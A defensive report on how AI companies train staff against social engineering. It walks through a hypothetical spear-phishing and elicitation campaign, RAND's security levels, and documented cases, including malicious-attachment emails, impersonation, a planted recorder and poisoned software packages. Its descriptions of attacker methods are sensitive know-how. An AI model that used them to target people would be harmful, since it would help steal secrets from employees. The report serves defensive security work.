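# Training AI Company Staff to Resist Social Engineering

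## What staff are being prepared for, and what AI companies teach them now

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating a person into giving away information, access or money. Spies and criminals used it long before computers. Its most familiar modern form is phishing, in which a deceptive message tries to get the recipient to open a file, visit a page, reveal a password or approve a login. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group.

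The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, hold secrets that foreign governments, criminals and competitors want. Many of their employees know some of those secrets or have access to them. This is the reason for awareness training, which teaches employees to recognise and respond to social engineering.

### One approach from start to finish

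In a hypothetical case, an intelligence officer wants to know how an AI company made its latest model so cheap to train. He has no way into the company's servers, so he looks for someone who could tell him.

He finds about forty names in old papers and professional profiles, and decides to target Priya, a mid-level researcher who published on training efficiency before she joined the company. He passes over the head of research, who knows more but gets messages from strangers every day, most of which an assistant throws away.

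Then he looks for personal details. He learns from a recorded talk, some social media posts and a conference programme that Priya misses university life, still advises a student, and will be in Vienna in March.

An attacker first emails a researcher as "Tomas", who invites her to a small workshop he is organising in Vienna and asks a sensible question about one of her papers. The invitation is the lure, which is the message, offer or file meant to draw the target in. Tomas is the pretext, the invented identity and story that make the lure seem legitimate. The email has no attachment or malicious link, so a spam filter has nothing to catch.

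Tomas spends the next two months building trust. He sends good comments on the student's draft and pays Priya a small fee for reviewing submissions. He also shares some gossip about a rival laboratory, so it would feel a little rude not to share some in return.

Over dinner in Vienna, Tomas remarks that nobody could train a model so cheaply without buying better data. Priya knows this is wrong and corrects him. Tomas has used elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through seemingly ordinary conversation, without openly asking for it. A week later he sends her a link to the workshop's shared folder, and the page asks for her work password. This message is spear phishing, and after two months of contact with Tomas, Priya has reason to trust it.

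Finally, he uses what he has gained: a two-sentence account of the method and, for a while, Priya's login. He writes from her account to a colleague, who sends the full design document because the request seems to come from Priya. The reviewing fee may also give him leverage over her, if her employer forbids outside payments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversaries often create their own leverage by talking someone into a small improper act, then revealing that it was a serious one and threatening to turn the person in.

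If Tomas had courted Priya, the same sequence would have been a honeypot, a romantic or sexual approach made to gain information, access or blackmail material.

Many attackers don't build a relationship with their target first. In a 2024 campaign that the security firm Proofpoint uncovered, attackers wrote to a few AI experts at a US company, posing as a user who was having trouble with an AI tool. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), they claimed that an attached file gave more details of the problem, but it contained malicious software. The pretext was plausible because answering confused users is a normal part of the job.

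In a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be easier to approach than most employees. Their profession values openness, so a technical question from a stranger looks like ordinary professional interest. AI systems are also complicated enough that there is always a plausible reason to ask about them. And people who work remotely have fewer chances to check in person whether a colleague really sent an email.

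### What staff can give away

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, an earlier RAND report (2024), treated them as an AI company's most valuable asset because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of producing the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so Priya could not hand them over at dinner, but she might have a login that brings an attacker closer to them.

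Training methods, by contrast, can sometimes be explained in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Participants in their workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Algorithmic insights also include knowledge of what does not work, which a researcher can reveal by shaking her head.

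Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A thief who lacks these can still sell the method to someone who has them.

Staff can also give away source code, sometimes far more than their own work requires. Five unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many unrelated projects (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

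Company plans are valuable too. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device. According to a court filing, the engineer had also searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The last item on the list is a colleague's trust, which is how the officer got his design document.

Very few people hold some of the most valuable knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that certain insights exist only in a few researchers' minds or in confidential design documents, and that the community of frontier researchers is fairly small. An adversary can therefore hope to meet many of them at the same few events. But more people can usually access a secret than understand it. Engineers, IT staff and executives' assistants all have some access, and a programme only for top researchers would miss them.

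### Three different aims

Priya's story could have gone better in three ways. She could have turned Tomas down, or said nothing useful at dinner. She could have told the security team about him that evening, before the link arrived. Or her company could have ensured that a stolen password would not open her account and that a colleague's message was not enough to release a design document.

A company preparing its staff for social engineering has three aims: fewer people deceived, faster reporting, and less damage when someone is deceived. It can do well at one and badly at another. For example, staff who spot most fake messages may still not report the one that fooled them. Training can directly help with the first two aims. The third depends mostly on how the company sets up its accounts, permissions and approvals, which have to work even when training fails.

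### What is publicly known about the companies' training

The main public account is a Wall Street Journal story of October 2026, which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. onvista's *Presse* (2026), a German news-agency summary of the story, reports that some of OpenAI's training sessions have covered honeypots. OpenAI also warns employees that someone may offer them money for trade secrets, and that strangers may listen to their conversations in cafés. It advises them not to wear the company's logo outside, and to leave nothing on whiteboards even in the office, in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Employees of other leading AI companies, which the summary does not name, hear similar warnings.

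The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) adds a few details from the same story. OpenAI's briefings use the example of an old Russian operation against American diplomats. Women arrived at hotel rooms with champagne, and when that failed, the Russians tried other women, and then men. Staff at top AI laboratories must use privacy screens on public transport. Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets, and Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious activity and document access by employees. These details call for some caution because The Korea Daily gives a different name and age for the arrested OpenAI engineer than Reuters does.

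The Anthropic and Google items are controls on staff and data rather than teaching. Almost all the public evidence on what the lessons contain is about OpenAI.

The café warning at least addresses a real habit. The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to insiders at several leading laboratories, and its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that employees were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. He would not name the laboratories.

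Nearly all of the reported teaching serves the first of the three aims. It tells people what an approach may look like and how to be a less convenient target. Neither news summary mentions what an employee should do after a suspicious contact, meaning an approach, online or in person, that may be an attempt to obtain protected information or recruit an employee. This is weak evidence of a gap, because journalists are more likely to report vivid details than a reporting procedure, and OpenAI may well teach one. The summaries also don't mention how long the sessions last, who must attend, or whether anyone has checked that they change behaviour, so someone designing a programme can borrow the list of topics but can't assume that teaching them works.

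The companies have also been hiring people with experience in intelligence work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of November 2026. Citing a person familiar with each company's plans, the newspaper reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also reported that Anthropic has hired former US intelligence personnel to look for "internal risk", which means monitoring its own employees.

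Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risk. In the filing for its stock market listing, it warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in such filings, but Anthropic also wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Recruiters and interviewers therefore need training as much as researchers do.

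### RAND's recommendations, then and now

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. In a newsletter summary of the report, RAND highlighted steps that companies could take right away: let fewer people access the model weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and hire outsiders to simulate realistic attacks. This was sensible advice for protecting the weights, but it had little to do with what researchers might reveal in casual conversation.

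Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took up that problem in July 2026. Their report extends the earlier one from weights to insights, and adds elicitation and former employees to the list of ways in which secrets escape. It describes five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker and each including everything in the levels below. These are the main measures that fall on staff:

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | What it adds for staff |
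|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights explicitly |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security awareness training; sharing only with those who need to know; protection for staff who report security concerns |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Background screening; spot checks; training on which information may pass between separated projects |
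| 4 | A hundred specialists with state support, one year, up to $10 million | Disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to coercion; travel approval; review of publications |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with state support, several years, up to $1 billion | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work on insights; possibly living quarters on site |

RAND introduces awareness training at level 2, but says only that researchers should be generally aware that adversaries may be after the company's secrets, which is too vague to build a course from. The experts also judged social engineering feasible for attackers of every grade, including the amateur with $1,000, so there is a fair case for starting the training before level 2.

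The experts' top concern was human intelligence, meaning the recruitment and manipulation of people. This reflects the judgement of 20 participants rather than a count of incidents. Three of the participants had expertise in such attacks, and one had expertise in AI research.

Some of the measures the newspapers describe fit RAND's higher levels. Keeping whiteboards clear and using software to detect odd behaviour belong to level 3, and Anthropic's rule requiring several people to authorise access resembles a level 4 measure. The levels are cumulative, so a few such measures do not put a company at level 3 or 4.

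From level 3 up, RAND relies increasingly on compartments, dividing secrets so that no one employee can reach them all. At level 4, even an employee planted by a foreign state should be able to reach only one area of research. Compartments would also limit what the officer could do with Priya's account. But they would slow Priya down too, and the experts disagreed about whether protection at the higher levels is worth such delays. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If DePue is right, management will find awareness training attractive partly because it doesn't slow work down, and may also rely on it to do what compartments are meant to do.

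## Building a threat picture from documented cases

OpenAI reportedly teaches its staff about honeypots, eavesdroppers, bribes and spies among the cleaners. Another company could copy that list and use documented cases to help decide which approaches deserve the most training time and what employees should do about each one.

For each case, the person building the programme should record the date, the target, the pretext, the channel, what the attacker wanted, what stopped the attempt, and how certain the attacker's identity is. The target shows who needs the lesson, and the pretext and channel supply a realistic example for it. What stopped the attempt is easy to overlook. If a spam filter blocked an email, the case is good evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show whether the email would have fooled anyone.

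Attribution, the judgement of who was behind an attack, helps a company decide how patient and well funded an attacker it should plan for. It matters less for the lesson of a case, because a malicious attachment does the same damage whoever sends it.

Trainers then have to turn the case into an action that engineers can practise, such as sending a stranger's file to the security team unopened, because a warning about China-linked hackers is too general to practise.

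### The supposed ChatGPT user

The best-documented case is the fake support request that Proofpoint uncovered in May 2024. Two organisations have described it from different sides.

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* says the campaign seemed to target fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Five months later, OpenAI announced that a group called SweetSpecter had tried to phish its staff (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) dates the emails to May and names the attachment as "some problems.zip". Proofpoint lists a file with the same name and found the same malware, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

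These two accounts almost certainly describe the same campaign, so a threat list should count it once. Someone working from headlines could easily count it twice, because some reports use the malware's name, SugarGh0st, and others use the group's name.

The attackers wrote from a free email account, posing as a ChatGPT user, and attached an archive containing a shortcut file. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a document full of plausible ChatGPT error messages, as the email had promised, while installing SugarGh0st. SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer, and it could record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files.

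SugarGh0st is a modified version of an old and widely available tool, and Proofpoint did not consider the malware or its delivery sophisticated. The attackers put their effort into choosing the recipients. Even that may not have been very hard, since almost all the addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns Proofpoint had seen appeared to be public.

Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The lure mentioned a particular AI tool, the recipients were AI experts, and the sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". That last detail is useful for training. A helpful employee who didn't open the file but forwarded the email to an engineer would have made it more dangerous, because the engineer would have received it from a trusted colleague.

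The attribution is only moderately firm. Cisco Talos, the security research group that first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, suggested that its operators used Chinese. Proofpoint found similar traces of the language in the group's earlier campaigns but no other supporting evidence, and could not link the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence. It noted that they coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about US efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI, but the report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious files that same day. OpenAI called the group "a suspected China-based adversary", relying on an assessment from a source it did not name. A trainer can fairly tell staff that the attackers probably spoke Chinese, but not that the Chinese government sent them.

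Filters stopped the emails that went to corporate accounts. OpenAI first learned of the campaign from an outside source, and its security team then contacted the employees who seemed to be targets. The attackers had also written to some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally protect. OpenAI did not explain what happened to those messages. The case shows that the filters protected corporate accounts, but not how staff would have handled the same email in a personal account.

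This suggests instructing employees to send unexpected requests for help to the support team without opening any files, and to report work-related approaches that reach their personal accounts.

The same attackers, or people with the same tools, have used other lures too. Cisco Talos found SugarGh0st samples disguised as a conference registration form and as the abstract of a research paper. Either would suit an AI researcher at least as well as a complaint about ChatGPT. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that shared infrastructure with the campaign. Their users had asked which themes would interest government employees, how to name attachments to get past filters, and how to vary a job recruitment message. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its models had given the attackers nothing they could not have found elsewhere. A course built on this case should therefore cover conference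 forms, papers and job messages as well as the ChatGPT complaint, which has already failed.

### The supposed Anthropic employee

In 2026 a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 tried to reach AI policy experts by posing as an Anthropic employee and as former US officials. Proofpoint gives a group a numbered name only after seeing enough activity to treat it as distinct. In 2024 the firm gave SweetSpecter a provisional label, UNK_SweetSpecter. A numbered name does not by itself show who a group works for.

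The pretext relied on status rather than a technical problem. Policy experts spend much of their time talking to AI company staff and people who have worked in government, so a message from either is welcome and fairly routine. A request for the expert's opinion is also flattering. As with Tomas's first email to Priya, the message may contain no link or attachment for a filter to catch.

TA419's choice of targets means more people need training. Policy staff may never see model weights or training code, but they may well know about unreleased products, negotiations with governments and which colleagues handle them. Outside experts often hear some of this in confidence.

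People have impersonated serving officials in much the same way. In December 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned that attackers had been posing as senior state officials, White House and Cabinet-level officials, and members of Congress since at least 2023. Their targets included the officials' relatives and acquaintances. On an encrypted messaging app, an impostor might discuss current events, ask about US policy or propose a meeting with someone important. Some asked for money or copies of personal documents.

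The alert advises people not to assume that a message from a current or former senior official is authentic. This advice is sound, but hard to follow without a way to check. Staff should practise finding contact details for the person's office or employer independently and asking there whether the message is real. They should not use a telephone number or address from the message, since an impostor who answered would say it was real.

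Attackers can also pose as AI company employees to deceive outsiders. Training Anthropic's employees doesn't protect a think-tank researcher who hears from an impostor. A company could publish an address where outsiders can check whether an employee really contacted them, and its policy staff could mention the address when they first write to someone. This would take little effort and would also alert the company to impersonation early.

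### The recording device at OpenAI

The most serious public case involves an employee. US prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer, with using or trying to use an "electronic, mechanical, or other device to intercept oral communications". The charge carries up to five years in prison and is not one of espionage or trade secret theft. It remains an allegation, and the law presumes him innocent.

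According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, company personnel found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there, but security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates.

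*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more details from the complaint. Investigators allege that before the device appeared, Alfozan asked a workplace productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations. They also cite requests from a chatbot account linked to his wife for help building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. On 5 October, he allegedly entered the conference room and seemed to look behind the television. That day, OpenAI's security staff reportedly found his unattended bag in another room, containing his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

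The government has since made wider claims. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. At least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government, and many of the conversations may have contained trade secrets. The article says the device was planted on 5 October, which conflicts with the Justice Department's dates, so retellings should use the department's. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

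A separate court filing describes the reported recruitment attempt. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED story, describes frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026. Prosecutors allege the royal was recruiting him to return to Saudi Arabia for a job on a forthcoming AI initiative. In May 2026, the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement.

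Prosecutors used these messages to argue that Alfozan might flee. In the reported excerpts, the royal does not ask him for secrets or recordings.

His lawyers dispute both the flight risk and the suggestion of spying. At a hearing on 19 October, William Pernik argued that his client held a green card, wanted to stay in the US and was weeks from citizenship, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still kept him in custody. Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles that offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

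Another of his lawyers, David Rizk, then filed a motion for his release. It stated that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked for his return to custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December. His attorney says Alfozan is complying with his release terms and will not flee.

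This case is less useful for a training programme than its fame suggests. Nobody has alleged that Alfozan was deceived, or that he had to deceive a colleague to plant the device. If the allegations are true, the main protections against him were locks, cameras and searches of meeting rooms. But OpenAI's own staff found the recorder, and employees can learn to leave an unfamiliar device where it is and call security, even if it looks as if it belongs to a colleague.

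The course should also cover the alleged job offer, but less dramatically than the headlines did. Governments openly recruit AI engineers, and an appeal to help one's home country is legal and often sincere. An intelligence officer could also use that appeal to make a first approach. Employees usually can't tell which it is, so the company should ask staff to mention any offer with links to a foreign government, and make clear that receiving one is no offence. Presenting the case as a story about Saudi colleagues would do harm, because employees with ties abroad are the most likely to receive such offers and will keep quiet about them if they expect suspicion.

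### When nobody at the company is fooled

Two more incidents at OpenAI in 2026 came through software that outsiders had written. Programmers build most modern programs from free components, and their computers often download new versions automatically. An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a popular component can reach thousands of companies without contacting any of their employees.

Axios, which is unrelated to the news outlet, is one such component. JavaScript programs use it to exchange data with websites. This attack did begin with deception. In March 2026, attackers posing as the founder of a real company approached Axios' lead maintainer, the volunteer who looks after the code. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video call, where he installed malware that looked like a missing update. The malware let them publish poisoned versions of Axios from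 his account. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, and the method resembles the fake job interviews that North Korean hackers use against engineers.

An automated process at OpenAI downloaded one of the poisoned versions, without any employee answering a message or opening a file. The process had access to the signing certificate that lets users' computers recognise OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

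In May 2026 attackers published poisoned versions of TanStack, a family of components for building websites, by exploiting weaknesses in the project's automated publishing system. They did not need to trick maintainers or steal their passwords. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers copied a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. Security researchers linked the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

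So an outsider's mistake made the Axios attack possible, and nobody was fooled in the TanStack case. The two employees whose devices were infected had done nothing that a course could have taught them to avoid. Researchers caught both attacks within hours, so companies can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before installing new software versions. They can also reduce it by limiting the credentials that developers' machines can access.

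Training still has a small role. Many engineers at AI companies maintain public software, so other companies depend on their judgement, as they did on the Axios maintainer's. These engineers should learn not to install anything at the request of someone they have met only online, even on a video call. Managers should not record every infected device as a failure of awareness, because an engineer who expects blame for a poisoned update has a reason to hide the next one.

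### The cases by approach

| Approach | Case | Who was behind it | What staff should practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help with a malicious file | SugarGh0st emails to OpenAI staff, May 2024 | Probably Chinese speakers; no proven link to a state | Sending strangers' files to security unopened, including those that reach personal accounts |
| False identity as an industry contact or former official | TA419's approaches to AI policy experts, 2026 | A group with a numbered Proofpoint name, which does not identify a sponsor | Checking the person through contact details found independently |
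| Job offer with government links | Alleged messages to Alfozan, 2025–2026 | An unnamed Saudi royal, according to prosecutors; no charge concerns the offer | Mentioning such offers to security early |
| Hidden recorder | OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Alfozan is charged and presumed innocent | Leaving unfamiliar devices in place and calling security |
| Deception of an outside software maintainer | Axios, March 2026 | A North Korean group, according to Google | Refusing to install software at an online contact's request |
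| Poisoned software without deception | TanStack, May 2026 | Researchers suspect the criminal group TeamPCP | Reporting odd behaviour by a device; the main defence is technical |

The publicly known cases may not resemble the most common ones. Victims disclose little. OpenAI described the SugarGh0st emails five months after they arrived, when it could report that its filters had blocked them, and a company that had lost a training method would have good reasons to keep quiet. Security vendors also have limited information. Proofpoint drew its conclusions from the systems it monitors, which would not pick up a dinner conversation or a message on a private phone. Failed attempts are also easier to publish than successful ones, partly because nobody may ever notice a successful one. The lack of honeypots and friendly strangers at conferences in the table is therefore weak evidence that they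 are rare, especially since the experts RAND consulted worried most about the recruitment and manipulation of people. Each row is good evidence that an approach is possible, but readers can learn almost nothing about how common it is by counting rows. A company can fill some of the gaps with its own employees' reports, private exchanges with other AI laboratories, and older cases from industries such as defence, where prosecutors have had longer to expose spying.

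## Reducing what outsiders can learn about researchers

The SugarGh0st attackers needed only a short list of email addresses. An attacker who plans to befriend a researcher or offer her a job needs to know much more, such as what she works on, who her colleagues are, and where she will be next month. Researchers and their employers publish much of this themselves, usually for good reasons.

### How the traces combine

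The officer who targeted Priya, the invented researcher, learned her research subject and the names of her former co-authors from her old papers. Her professional profile gave the month she joined the company. Later, the company's report on its new model listed her as a contributor under "training efficiency", so she was still working on her old subject and probably knew why the model was so cheap to train.

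The officer identified Priya's colleagues from a public code repository. Each change includes its author's name, an email address and a time, and the site shows who reviewed it. The same two people approved most of Priya's changes, so the officer knew whose names to mention and, later, whom to impersonate. He learned where to meet her from the Vienna conference programme and what to talk about from her posts about a student.

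The officer learned so much because the same name, photograph or email address let him connect one item to the next, though no single item would have worried Priya's employer.

Scholars have done this on a large scale for harmless purposes. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) traced where the talent at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came from, starting with the 223 people credited on five of its papers. The researchers took publication records and affiliations from OpenAlex, a research catalogue, and wrote scripts to reconstruct each person's career. They could review 211 of the 223 comprehensively, according to the full paper, published by the Hoover Institution. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work. An intelligence officer could use the same method to find employees of a US company who once studied in the officer's country.

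Job adverts reveal less about individuals and more about a company's plans. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* uses adverts from six companies, on the grounds that employers have to reveal which skills they want. If an advert describes a team's unsolved problem, a fake recruiter can also learn from it what to ask the team's members about.

### What AI companies publish about their staff

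Some model reports are close to organisation charts. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) groups the contributors to a family of open language models by workstream, such as pre-training data or post-training data, and underlines the leads. Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) marks workstream leads with an asterisk and names the people behind the fine-tuning framework. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the Tencent email addresses of three project leaders beside the author list.

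DeepSeek even marks the people who have left its team in its author lists. Anyone who compares the June list in *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with the September list in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) can see that at least two people left in between. A rival's recruiter would like to know this, and so would a spy, because former employees remember the methods but no longer have a security team to call.

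Other reports reveal less about researchers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) and Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) list names without roles. ByteDance's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) identifies some of its listed names as "internal aliases". An alias is harder to match with a professional profile, though it may also help an impostor sound like a colleague.

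In May 2026 OpenAI named only itself as the author of a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. His argument was about credit rather than security. Leaving out the researchers' names would not have hidden them, since the blog had already named those who prompted the model and checked the proof.

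These examples don't amount to a general move towards hiding staff in 2025 and 2026. Within about a month, Google published one list with roles and one without. But most of these reports accompany models that anyone can download, and companies may be more guarded about the people behind their most secret work.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, across five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has dropped notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The figures stop in 2024 and don't show whether secrecy caused the drop.

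### Chosen for their employer

Some attackers care more about who employs a person than about what she does. On 17 November 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, for allegedly acting as an agent of Moscow and surveilling employees of a Silicon Valley defence company (Quinn, *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, 2026). The indictment does not name the company, but Reuters and BBC News Russian identified it as Palantir, whose data analysis systems the Pentagon and Ukraine use (Meduza, *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees*, 2026). D'iu also faces charges of interstate stalking and identity document fraud. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of the charges in court.

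*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court documents. D'iu's handlers allegedly recruited him through the messaging app Telegram and sent him "target packages" on employees, including one executive. The packages covered each person's relatives, career, home address, and supposed strengths and weaknesses. One of his tasks was to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. All four addresses in his handlers' messages belonged to employees.

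He also allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the Palo Alto office. He carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from any employees in range. It is unclear from the filings whether they obtained any data.

On 3 September, D'iu allegedly followed a female employee for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco. He made illegal turns and ran a red light as she tried to lose him. She called 911, and when officers traced his rented car, he told them he had wanted to ask her on a date. According to *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026), he then changed cars and left California, but came back to continue his assignments. The authorities arrested him in October.

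The press accounts don't explain how the handlers compiled their packages. Publicly available information may have helped, and D'iu allegedly searched online for several employees' home addresses. But security footage showed his car outside the office on the days before the pursuit, and may also show him trying to follow two other employees. Someone who waits outside the office can find Palantir staff without looking anyone up, even if employees don't display the company logo.

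Employees can at least practise calling the police and driving to them instead of going home, as the woman did. They can also tell their families not to confirm who lives in the house if a delivery driver asks. D'iu reportedly said his handlers had chosen the company because it was helping Ukraine. An AI company that works with armed forces could attract similar attention, and its receptionists would need this training as much as its researchers.

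### The exposure review

In an exposure review, a company looks up its own staff as an attacker would, then decides what to change.

The company should start by listing its sensitive roles. Access and knowledge matter more than rank, so the list should include people who can reach model weights, people who know unpublished methods, and the assistants and IT staff who handle other people's accounts and calendars. The list would be valuable to an intelligence officer, so very few employees should be able to open it.

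Someone from outside Priya's team then searches for her, using only what a stranger could reach. He should start with the company's name instead of hers, because an attacker often doesn't yet know whom to target. Once he finds her, he follows her name, photographs and usernames from site to site. A fixed time limit, say two hours, lets the company compare results between people and years. The company should tell Priya about the search beforehand, and the searcher should not befriend her under a false name or keep notes on her health, religion or politics, because staff who suspect the security team of keeping files on them will tell it less.

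The next step is to decide what to remove. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a Berlin research institute's summary of a phishing experiment, recommends reducing the "public linkability" of personal information. In practice this means looking first for the items that connect other items. For Priya, the decisions might look like this:

| Trace | What it gives an attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from her university years | Her subject and former co-authors | Leave them; she needs the credit and copies are everywhere |
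| Entry in the model report | Her current project | List names without teams in the next report |
| Work email address in public code | A link between her code and her employer | Use a separate address for future changes |
| Professional profile | Her employer, start date and team | Keep the employer, drop the team |
| Conference programme | Where she will be in March | Keep the talk; don't post her hotel or free evenings |
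| Posts about her student | A subject for friendly conversation | Her choice, once she knows how a stranger could use them |
| Home address on a people-search site | A place to wait for her | Request removal and check again later |

The company should also separate public addresses from internal ones. Papers and talks can list a shared team address, or one that Priya uses only for outsiders. She then knows that any message sent there comes from outside, even if it has a colleague's name on it. Neither of these public addresses should be her login name or be usable to reset her password. The separation fails if everyone's internal address is their first name and surname, because an attacker can guess it.

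Then someone goes through the findings with Priya in private. This may be the most useful step, because it helps even with traces that nobody can remove. Once she has seen how easily a stranger could learn about Vienna and her student, she knows that a message mentioning both doesn't prove the sender knows her. The company can't order her to edit her personal accounts, but she may well want to.

The company should repeat the review when someone changes role, before a major publication or conference, and when someone leaves. People-search sites may list an address again after taking it down, so one removal request is rarely enough.

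### What colleagues can look up

Information that Priya removes from the web may still be in the staff directory. Many companies let every employee see who reports to whom, who works on which project and who is travelling. This is convenient for colleagues, but an attacker with one stolen login, or an employee secretly working for someone else, can look up the same details. The engineer in the OpenAI recording case allegedly used a workplace tool in this way.

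Companies can set calendars to show most colleagues only whether someone is free, and share travel plans only with those who need them. AI assistants that search company documents need the same limits, because they can gather in one answer information that would take a person hours to find. The directory should still list names and telephone numbers so that staff have a reliable way to check whether a colleague really sent a message.

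Some companies also restrict what employees can see in the office. Constantin relays the Financial Times' report that Meta's Superintelligence Lab sits in a building that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Such barriers hide researchers' work better than their identities, since anyone can watch who enters the building.

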